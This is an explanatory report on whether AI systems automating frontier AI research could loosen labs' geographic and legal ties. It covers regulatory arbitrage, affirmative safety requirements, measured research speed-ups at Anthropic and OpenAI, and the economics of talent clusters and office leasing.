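# Would automating AI research loosen the ties that hold frontier AI labs in place?

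## What holds a frontier lab in one place, and what would it mean to escape its rules?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are both headquartered in San Francisco and rely on very large data centers in other states. Governments have begun to write safety rules for such companies, but every rule has a limited reach. Whether a lab could escape a rule by moving depends on what ties it to its current location. One of those ties is its researchers, and AI systems now do some of their work.

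Anything that makes it costly or unlawful for a lab to move its work can go by the name of an anchor. Six matter here:

1. Researchers. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and many of them live and change jobs in one talent cluster, the San Francisco Bay Area. A lab that leaves risks losing them to a rival that stays.
2. Chips. The processors that train and run models are expensive, other companies often own the ones a lab uses, and export law may require a government license before they cross a border.
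3. Power and data centers. A new site needs electricity at a scale that many grids cannot supply soon. In Northern Virginia, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, the wait for a grid connection grew from two years to as much as seven.
4. Capital. Investors who pay for a site expect a tenant who stays. In August 2026 Anthropic and two investment firms, Macquarie (2026) and GIC, announced a company that will build data centers and lease them to Anthropic under long-term agreements, with an initial focus on the United States.
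5. Customers. A lab that wants to sell in a market may have to follow that market's rules, wherever the lab itself sits.
6. Government power to block exit. A state can forbid a takeover, refuse an export license or stop a founder at the airport.

The need for compute (the processing capacity of AI chips), energy, capital and specialised expertise also limits frontier AI development to a handful of companies, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). A regulator therefore has few firms to watch, and a lot to lose if one of them leaves.

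### The parts of a lab that can move separately

The parts of a lab can move separately. In its discussion of cross-border flight, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) distinguishes a company that relocates its business from one that only sends its workloads to a place with lower standards. A finer division is more useful here, into four parts: the lab's legal seat, where the company is incorporated; its staff; its machines, whether owned or rented; and the risky activity itself. That activity could be a training run, an experiment with a dangerous capability, or internal deployment, meaning the developer's use of its own model inside the company.

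At OpenAI, these parts are already in different states. The parent body, OpenAI, Inc., is a Delaware nonprofit corporation, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025). OpenAI's headquarters are in California, and its main training site is in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-5.5 in Abilene, on infrastructure run by the cloud company Oracle. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) names Abilene as the training site for GPT-6 Astra too, though this is a press report, not a company statement.

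Oracle owns the chips at Abilene and OpenAI uses them, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in a directory that the research group Epoch AI compiles from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. By September 10, 2026, six of the eight buildings were running, with 618 megawatts of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that all eight will have 824 megawatts and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. The first building took about sixteen months from land clearing to operation, which gives a rough idea of how long a lab would need to set up somewhere new, even with a welcoming state and a developer that builds its own gas plant.

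The evidence on staff is thinner. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) that attributes its growth "in large part" to its home in California and the access to talent that came with it. OpenAI had a strong reason to flatter California, since it needed the Attorney General not to object. The memorandum mentions thousands of jobs in the state but doesn't break them down by city or role, so the location of the headquarters is only a proxy for where the researchers work.

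Anthropic shows why the activity should be listed separately from the machines. Its staff work from large offices in San Francisco (Walter-Warner, 2025), while Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists a huge site in Indiana whose chips belong to Amazon. That site is part of Project Rainier, a cluster that Semafor reported was spread over three states. Anthropic used most of the chips to answer users' requests, but it trained on some of them in the evening and paused those runs during the day. So machines used for a heavily regulated activity at night can be used for an ordinary one the next day. A lab with capacity at several sites could in principle change where it does its riskiest work without moving any chips.

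Labs can already separate their data centers from their researchers without automating research. The three largest AI data centers that Epoch AI lists are in Tennessee, Indiana and Texas, none of them near the Bay Area. Researchers therefore don't tie the machines to one place, but they plausibly keep a lab's headquarters in California, and with it whatever rules apply to the company because its people and business are there.

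The memorandum is an example of such a rule. California law gives the Attorney General supervision over charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California, and OpenAI's nonprofit does both. In the memorandum, OpenAI promised that a safety committee of the nonprofit's board would keep its authority over model development and release, including the power to halt a release. The promise applies wherever the computers are, so it would still bind OpenAI if it trained a model in Texas. Moving OpenAI's headquarters out of California would require 21 days' notice to the Attorney General, but the memorandum does not ban the move outright.

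### Another state, or another country

A lab that moves within the United States faces few legal barriers, but it escapes state law at most. Chips need no export license to go from California to Texas, employees need no visa, and the same federal government has authority in both states. Many states also want to host data centers. OpenAI and its partners reviewed over 300 proposals from more than 30 states when they chose five more sites for Stargate, their data-center program. Labs can change their plans late, too. OpenAI meant to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts but then directed that capacity to other locations, according to Epoch AI.

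Leaving the country could put a lab beyond the reach of national law, but the government can intervene. The clearest recent case is Manus, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for its users) made by a startup founded in Beijing in 2022. In mid-2025 the firm laid off dozens of staff in China and moved its core personnel to Singapore. A source with knowledge of the company told AFP that the main cause was a US investigation into an American investor in the firm, so the move was made for financial reasons (News, *Caught between great powers*, 2026). Meta then agreed to buy Manus for a reported $2 billion. In April 2026 China's economic planning body prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to withdraw it. Chinese authorities pointed out that the startup still relied on Chinese talent and technology, and they reportedly barred two cofounders from leaving the country (Fortune,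 2026). By August Manus had separated from Meta and was operating independently again (CNA, *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*, 2026).

Manus builds applications and has never trained frontier models, and an American lab would face different powers from the ones China used. Still, although Manus's staff and product had left China, its parent company was registered there, and what remained there was enough for Beijing to undo the deal.

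### Arbitrage, and the duty to prove safety

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing where to locate a firm, its machines or its activities so that weaker rules apply. The firm changes the facts so that a rule no longer covers it, which is different from breaking the rule. This is likely when rules differ between places and moving is cheap. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) studies a case that met both conditions, cryptocurrency token sales after US enforcement stiffened in 2017. Token sales were designed to be mobile, whereas a frontier lab with a thirty-billion-dollar campus is close to immobile, at least as far as its machines are concerned.

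Lawmakers can respond by choosing a different legal trigger, the fact that brings a firm under a law. The EU's AI Act, for instance, extends to providers established outside the Union if they intend the system's output to be used inside it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes the Act's drafters giving the need to prevent circumvention as a reason.

How strongly a lab would want to move depends on what the rule requires. Many rules require documents, such as a published safety plan, an incident report or a model registration. An affirmative safety requirement makes a developer show that its system is safe enough before it may proceed. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which regulators set a threshold for each kind of risk and the developer must present evidence that its activities stay below it. One illustrative threshold is a 1 in 100,000 chance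 that AI-enabled biological weapons lead to a major global security risk. The scheme is based on nuclear power regulation, which requires evidence that a reactor design's expected frequency of core damage is below once in 10,000 years.

Some proposals place this test very early. *Certified Safe* (2024) would require approval before development as well as before deployment. *Taking control* (2023) would bar a developer from running a dangerous experiment at all unless it can produce affirmative evidence of safety, but concedes that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety" in practice. A company can always write a report, but it may be unable to supply this kind of proof however much it spends.

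A little arithmetic makes the gap visible; the formula is an inference from these proposals and not a published model. Let V be what a project is worth to the lab, c the cost of the paperwork, p the chance that the regulator accepts the safety case, and D the loss from waiting when it does. Staying put under a duty to publish costs c. Staying put under a duty to prove safety costs

c + (1 − p)V + pD.

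The lab has a financial motive to move when the cost of staying exceeds M, the full cost of moving, including any customers it gives up. Suppose V is $10 billion, D is $1 billion, c is $20 million and p is 0.7 (all invented figures). The duty to publish would cost $20 million, which is too little to make a lab move. The duty to prove safety would cost about $3.7 billion, and as p falls towards zero, that cost approaches the value of the whole project.

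Even when regulators approve a model, the delay can be substantial. Baidu held back its chatbot ERNIE for roughly six months while Chinese regulators completed a mandatory security assessment, which it eventually passed, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). But *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers might come to compete over who has the best safety case, since a good one reassures business customers and limits liability. If that happened, approval would be valuable in itself and labs would have less reason to leave, though this probably wouldn't hold for a lab that cannot pass.

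When a rule applies matters as much as how strict it is. If it applies when a model goes on sale, a lab gains little by moving, because its customers stay where they are. But training and internal deployment don't involve customers, so a lab could do either one elsewhere, and a law triggered by sales wouldn't apply until the lab released a model.

### An early statement of the worry, and a chain to test

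In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, a group that included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argued for safety standards, with licensing as one option. They listed how to avoid "regulatory flight" among the uncertainties. Rules could prove counterproductive if they gave companies an incentive "to move their activities to jurisdictions with less onerous rules." The word "activities" fits because a lab can move its work elsewhere without relocating itself.

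Their suggested remedy relies on the customer anchor. They proposed applying the rules to the models that people in a jurisdiction can use, because people are unlikely to relocate for a different model and companies want to sell to them. They pointed to the "California Effect" and the "Brussels Effect", in which firms voluntarily follow Californian or EU rules beyond those borders. The remedy is weaker where the market is smaller, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) raises the concern that the United Kingdom's market may be too small to rule out companies leaving. The remedy also does much less for work that never reaches a user.

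Anderljung and colleagues also listed, as a separate uncertainty, whether advanced models would keep needing large amounts of resources, because their regulatory scheme partly relied on that. The passage on flight does not cover what happens if the scarce resource changes from people to machines. The hypothesis starts from that possibility. If AI systems did more of the research, where researchers live would matter less, and compute and power would decide where a lab works. Regulatory arbitrage would then become easier or harder.

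Each link can fail on its own, and the sections below test them one at a time. Measured automation may be smaller than the labs' own figures suggest. Or it may be large but make a few people's judgment more valuable than before, which would give a lab even more reason to stay near them. Even if compute is the scarce input, a lack of electricity or export licenses may leave few places to put it.

It is unclear whether automating AI research would loosen or tighten a lab's ties to one place. A lab that needs fewer people can put its headquarters in more places, so it is less bound to any one set of rules. But it also needs more chips and power, which depend on large, visible data centers that take more than a year to build and usually belong to someone else. Between American states, the loosening could well be the stronger effect, because many states want the data centers. Between countries,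 the need for chips and power seems to matter more, because a government that can see the chips can also block their export.

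## How much AI research do AI systems do now?

By late 2026, AI systems wrote most of Anthropic's code and did much of the work around experiments at OpenAI, while people at both companies still chose what to study and judged the results. It is harder to say how much of the rest of the research is automated, because most of the evidence comes from the labs and each lab measures something different.

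Automation of AI research means AI systems doing work that human AI researchers and engineers did. It comes in degrees, and four of them help to place the evidence:

1. Writing code. A person decides what a program should do, and the system writes it.
2. Running experiments under direction. A person specifies the task, and the system builds the experiment, runs it and fixes what breaks.
3. Leading projects under supervision. A person gives a broad instruction and keeps watch, while the system does most of the work from start to finish.
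4. Setting priorities. The system decides which questions are worth time and chips, and when to give up on one.

### Writing code

Anthropic says that Claude writes about 80% of its code, and that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Neither figure measures research. People still have to check what the agents write, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck. Anthropic calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speed-up when only part of a process gets faster. If a share a of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes

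1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

times as fast. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time (an invented figure) and agents make it eight times as fast. The project then goes about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding could only double its speed.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based his estimate on the amount of code produced instead of the speed of coding (Kwa 2026). Under every economic model he tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. He assumed that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is a strong assumption because agents can easily produce long code. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Claude checked the mathematics, but no person other than Kwa did.

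### Running experiments and leading projects

OpenAI's evidence is mostly about experiments done under human direction. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that, by the company's own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of human labor. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. But as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent may spend eight hours on something that no person would have bothered to do.

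The success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed researchers' requests, and sorted the requests by how long each would take a person. In the last six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Since that share excludes failed tasks, agents finished fewer than half of all such tasks alone. The definition of the intern also includes tasks that take a few days, where agents presumably need more help.

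Another sign of change is that experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, though the company's supply of compute had also grown. Researchers also ask one another for technical help less often than before, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting.

Anthropic goes further and claims that its AI leads projects. In September 2026 it published an R&D Automation Index, based on a scale that Epoch AI developed for a list of more than sixty AI research tasks. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, the scale runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with no human in the loop. At level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. By August Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development,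 up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but none was at level 5.

Some of the jump is probably real because it is so large, but the index is a prototype with obvious weaknesses. Anthropic built it from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and had its own models make the ratings. A model that misjudges how much help it needed on a task could make the same error when rating that task. AI could also lead 26% of the work but produce less than 26% of the progress, since the tasks that people keep may be the ones that matter most.

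### A test on open questions

Neither lab's figures show whether an agent can do research when nobody has defined the task well. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas of language models, and the other about detecting when tables of data no longer resemble what a model was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, credits for AI chips and access to the open web. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would grade a conference submission.

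They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. The agents debugged their machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, while people stepped in to patch a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Of the eleven collaborators who had made a prediction about this beforehand, nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

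The agents' judgment was much worse than their engineering. One planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both started with their most ambitious idea, dropped it after a weak test on a small dataset, and wrote up a negative result. Their own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all of these faults recurred.

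Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the answers they were grading. They might also have preferred their own answers, which they had spent months on. Stronger models have come out since. A bigger uncertainty, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, is how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. If a lab makes most of its progress by improving known measures step by step, agents with poor research judgment could still speed it up a lot.

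### Has the research sped up?

The best outside evidence on speed comes from METR, whose staff examined Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and interviewed about fifteen people there. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

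According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. On a simple reading, if the rate rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the rise, Anthropic's rate would have reached about 1.2 without AI.

Staff put their own gains much higher. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output with the model Mythos Preview, according to gentic.news. By October, staff in informal Slack polls estimated about a twelvefold increase with the newest internal model. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample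 size and framing. Some of the gap between twelvefold and twofold is probably exaggeration. The rest could be real gains that run into other limits, such as code review or a shortage of chips for experiments.

METR's own estimate may also be too high. The benchmark index favors tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison years. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. In a reply carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell by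 how much.

Anthropic's official position changed quickly that autumn. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI assistance with research doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. In September the company had not yet found a sustained doubling. Its system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the card for Haiku 5.5 later gave 1.7. METR's estimate was higher, partly because it included models Anthropic had not released.

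On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to the reasoning quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had concluded in its card for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The two statements are compatible, but the November 10 determination is partly a forecast. METR was less cautious about existing systems, judging it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

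Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains behind the doubled pace come mainly from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work, though METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon contribute more. So the strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from a lab where people still direct most of the projects.

### When might the rest follow?

Benjamin Todd, an AI writer quoted by thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's index and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI wants to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

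Extrapolating from the published index is risky because it gives only two dated readings for the share of work that Claude leads. If that share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach about 76% in August 2027. If the odds keep multiplying as they did between February and August 2026, the share will pass 90% by February 2027. Both calculations are illustrations, and both fit the same two readings. A project that Claude leads still has a human supervisor, so even 100% on this measure would fall short of full automation.

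Events have already cast doubt on forecasts of both fast and slow progress. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government to expect "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was skeptical. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on November 30, 2026, that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to "in the near future". The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, by contrast, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, but METR's range starts at 1.3.

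CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that experts at a July 2025 workshop, held before any of these measurements existed, disagreed about how likely highly automated research was. Some regarded AI research tools as a mundane extension of older software. METR's evidence makes that view hard to hold for Anthropic, but it doesn't settle whether the remaining human work will be automated as the coding has been.

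### What people still do

People still choose the research questions. At OpenAI, they set priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text that coding agents produce there, though this share is weak evidence by itself because an important decision may take only a sentence. Models also seem to be improving at smaller choices. In tests on Anthropic's research sessions, the best model's proposed next step beat the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, gentic.news reports. But choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing the project, and Anthropic still counts knowing which problems matter as a human advantage.

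People also still do most of the judging of results. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers spotted many of the flaws that human experts later raised, but the reviewers listed fatal flaws alongside minor complaints, and the agents gave them all similar weight. Both papers were bad, so the experiments don't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one.

A third task is allocating compute, including deciding whether to scale up, pause or deploy a model. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, chip use for Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59.2% in a week in the workloads it analyzed. Increased use for other models offset about 85% of the drop, and colleagues said researchers found other uses for the chips. The agents in the NeurIPS experiments couldn't sensibly spend a budget of $3,000.

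Labs have gone furthest in automating the supervision of AI agents. Around 30,000 agents work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. According to Mint, a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person. A small team could read those 50 from almost anywhere, but the longer research tasks at OpenAI still need researchers to correct the agents as they work.

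## Would labs still need to be where the researchers are?

A lab that needs fewer researchers may still have to sit near the ones it keeps, because people in a specialized trade gain from having others of the same trade close by. The economist Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890, gave three reasons why an industry that has settled in one place is likely to stay there for a long time:

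1. A shared pool of labor. Employers go where they will find a good choice of skilled workers, and skilled workers go where many employers want them.
2. Specialized suppliers. Other trades grow up nearby to serve the industry, and because they work for many firms they can keep expensive machinery busy.
3. Knowledge that spreads between people. Neighbors discuss one another's improvements, take up new ideas and combine them with their own.

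A local pool of labor protects both employers and workers. Marshall gave the example of an isolated factory, whose owner struggles to replace a specialist and whose specialists have nowhere else to go if they lose their jobs. He added that employers and workers both like to be able to part easily when they fall out. A researcher at Anthropic can quit and join OpenAI without moving house, but she couldn't do that from a lab in a remote state. AI agents don't need other employers nearby, so a lab that relies on them has fewer workers who do. Agents could also make the cluster less useful to the remaining researchers. If every lab in San Francisco cut its research staff by nine-tenths, a researcher who quit would find fewer openings there and have less reason to stay.

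Specialized suppliers already do little to keep a frontier lab in San Francisco, since its data centers are in other states. Labs buy from nearby law firms, recruiters and small software companies, but AI agents could plausibly take over some of those firms' work.

The effect on the spread of knowledge is harder to judge. Agents already replace some of the technical help that colleagues at OpenAI used to give one another. But Marshall also thought that people in a cluster recognize good work quickly and build on it, which is closer to the judgment that agents still lack.

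Marshall also thought the railway, the printing press and the telegraph were making life easier for isolated employers, but he didn't conclude that industries would scatter. Cheaper freight lets each place buy more from far away, which concentrates production, while easier travel lets skilled workers take their trade to new places. Agents could likewise spread AI research out or concentrate it. A lab can run them from anywhere, but a small group in San Francisco can also use them to do work that once needed offices in several cities.

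### What a cluster adds

The best measurement of what people gain from a cluster comes from *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021), which used patent records to track 109,846 inventors over time. The ten largest clusters in each field held 69% of US inventors in computer science, 77% in semiconductors and 59% in biology. When inventors moved to a city with a large cluster in their own field, the number and quality of their patents rose substantially. Because the records cover the same person before and after a move, this increase isn't simply due to better inventors choosing bigger clusters.

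These inventors worked before coding agents existed, and patents are at best a rough measure of what a frontier lab produces. Still, the result shows what a lab might lose by leaving. The size of the loss depends on how human work combines with the agents' work. Suppose researchers become 10% less productive when they leave a cluster (an invented figure). If agents produce 80% of the lab's output on their own and people produce the rest, the lab loses 2% of its output. If people's judgment steers everything the agents do, the lab loses 10%, the same as it would without agents.

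A little evidence suggests that AI has not yet begun to spread skilled work out. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) found that jobs exposed to generative AI stayed clustered in three of the city's business districts after the release of ChatGPT, and that the clustering may have intensified. The paper's proposed explanation is tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people pass on face to face because nobody has written it down. But a study of neighborhoods within one city can't show whether a company could leave the city, and chatbots are very different from agents that run experiments.

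American data is more mixed. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) reports that generative AI makes up a distinctly higher share of hiring in San Jose, San Francisco and Seattle than in other large American cities. It also finds that remote work leads firms to adopt more generative AI, and that the effect is about as large when those three hubs are excluded. So a company can use AI heavily with a scattered workforce. This doesn't show that a company can build frontier models that way, since most firms in such data buy their AI from others.

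### Know-how that copies as files

Automating research could weaken the tie between labs and the places where researchers live, partly because a lab with fewer researchers would have fewer people to persuade to relocate. Its know-how could also be easier to move. Much of that know-how is in the lab's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), code and experiment logs. A person who debugs a training run keeps part of the lesson in her head, while an agent doing the same work leaves a transcript that the company can keep and copy to another office. Distance adds almost nothing to the cost of moving such files, though sending them abroad may require a government license.

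People who think about AI strategy take this kind of movement for granted. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a tabletop game in which players act as governments and AI companies. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events across the games. This is evidence that players find such theft plausible, but it doesn't show how well stolen files work without the people who made them. Players also tried to collect AI researchers, chips and data, so they evidently didn't treat files as a full substitute for people.

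There is good reason to doubt that files are enough. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could read the open web and still showed poor research judgment. Logs record what a lab tried and what happened, but they are less likely to record why an experienced researcher thought one result was worth pursuing and another was noise.

Knowledge also passes between labs, mostly through people who change jobs. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of prospective hires. A lab in a cluster can learn from its neighbors, but it can also lose knowledge to them. If a lab's own agents made most of its discoveries, it would have less to learn from nearby rivals and more to lose to them. A leading lab might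 then see some distance as an advantage.

### Why the remaining people could matter more

Automating most of a job can make the rest of it more valuable. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) uses a version of the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, in which the qualities of all the tasks in a job multiply, so every task has to go well. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that haven't been automated. Automating one of them lets her spend longer on the others and do them better.

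In a hypothetical week, a researcher spends four hours on each of ten tasks. The quality of her work on each task is proportional to the square root of the time she spends on it, and her total output is the product of the ten qualities. If agents take over eight of the tasks and match her quality, she can spend twenty hours on each of the other two. The quality of each rises by a factor of √5, so total output is √5 × √5 = 5 times as high. But if the agents reach only 90% of her original quality on each of their eight tasks, output is 5 × 0.9⁸, or about 2.2 times the original level. At 80%, output is only about 0.8 times the original level.

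In the good case, the lab depends on her more than before. If she leaves and nobody competent takes over her two tasks, the agents' work is worth very little, because the values of the tasks are multiplied together and one value near zero brings the result near zero. Gans and Goldfarb therefore find that labor income can rise under partial automation. They also argue that common measures of AI exposure, which add up the automatable tasks in a job, overstate job losses when the tasks depend on one another.

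That doesn't guarantee that every remaining researcher becomes more valuable. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay by Gans, also covers cases in which wages fall because expertise is less scarce. The effect depends on which tasks machines take, because automating the hard ones leaves work that more people can do, while automating the routine ones leaves work that fewer can. In AI research, agents have so far taken over the engineering, while people still choose the questions and judge the results. Those seem to be the rarer skills, which favors the researchers who have them.

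A second objection is that the researchers whom automation displaces could replace those who remain. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which better machines raise wages by making labor more productive, but also lower them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. When the tasks depend on one another strongly enough, the two effects cancel exactly in the long run and wages stagnate. The model treats workers as interchangeable, which frontier researchers are not. But a lab that needed only a tenth of its research staff would have many former employees to call on if one of the remaining researchers left, and some of them could surely do the job.

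### What pay, hiring and offices show

Labs acted in 2026 as though a few researchers mattered a great deal. Axios reports that within a month Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel Prize winner in chemistry, to Anthropic. Meta spent heavily to recruit leading researchers, several of whom soon left. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, a startup she had cofounded, and reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, which could make such researchers less necessary.

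Some researchers expect this to succeed. They told Axios that they have a limited time in which their expertise commands a premium, because AI may eventually do more of their work. That fits both sides of the argument, because researchers are worth more only while they are the bottleneck. The evidence on pay is weak, though. It consists of remarks about "extraordinary compensation" by researchers, a recruiter and a financial adviser, without salary data, and rich companies competing for people in a small field would bid up pay even if AI agents did none of the work.

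Besides pay, top researchers say they care about access to computing power, influence over what a company builds and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach. A lab could offer all three in a new city, so it might not have to pay every researcher extra to move.

Office leases show where labs expect their people to work. In January 2026 Anthropic leased an entire tower in downtown San Francisco for thirteen years, when it had 2,500 employees worldwide, 1,300 of them locally, according to SFist's *Anthropic Signs Lease For Entire 27-Story Downtown Tower* (2026). The building's owners, DivcoWest and Blackstone Real Estate, say it has 466,000 square feet and is in "AI Alley", a stretch of downtown that is filling up with AI companies. By spring Anthropic had more than 1.1 million square feet in the city, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic, the company behind AI-chatbot Claude, eyeing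 expansion*. Office leasing across San Francisco approached a thirty-year high, largely because of AI firms, according to The Real Deal's *SF office leasing activity rides AI wave to near 30-year high* (2026).

The lease is strikingly long for a company that had told the US government to expect "powerful AI" by early 2027. Thirteen years was a long time to commit if Anthropic's leaders thought the location of its staff would soon stop mattering. But a tenant can get out of a lease, as happened at the sixteen-story building Anthropic has also taken in New York. According to Commercial Observer's *AI Giant Anthropic Near Deal to Lease All of 330 Hudson Street* (2026), the publisher Pearson once leased most of the building and had the building's machinery upgraded to meet its own extensive requirements, then sublet all its space and left in 2018.

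Outside San Francisco, the labs are expanding into places that already have many specialists. The building Anthropic has leased in New York has 466,000 square feet, compared with about 15,000 in its existing office there, according to The Real Deal's *Anthropic finalizes Hudson Square 466K sf building lease* (2026). The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic expands in Seattle, signs South Lake Union lease* reports that the company confirmed a lease for 113,000 square feet in the district where Amazon built its campus, reportedly to draw on local tech talent.

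London shows the pattern best. AI companies signed for 565,000 square feet of offices there in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*). By the second quarter they accounted for as much as a third of the office space that tenants took in central London (Business Quarter, 2026, *AI companies drive London office demand*). Anthropic took room for 800 people and OpenAI for 544, though each had only about 200 in the city. Both chose the area around King's Cross, where Google DeepMind and Meta already have offices (Eastern Eye, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's push to make London their next big base*). The labs are choosing to locate next to the competitors most likely to poach their staff, which fits the clustering Marshall described.

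Both companies gave talent as a reason. When OpenAI announced that London would become its largest research hub outside the United States, its research chief, Mark Chen, cited Britain's talent and universities, according to Business Recorder's *OpenAI to make London its biggest research hub outside US* (2026). Companies tend to praise their hosts, but OpenAI's actions also suggest that it wanted researchers in Britain even without the data center. It announced its new London office a week after pausing its main data-center project in the country, RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* reports.

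Politics may also have played a part. After Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over the military use of its models, British officials reportedly tried to attract the company with proposals for a bigger London office and a second stock listing there. Anthropic's expansion followed, but that doesn't show that their efforts caused it.

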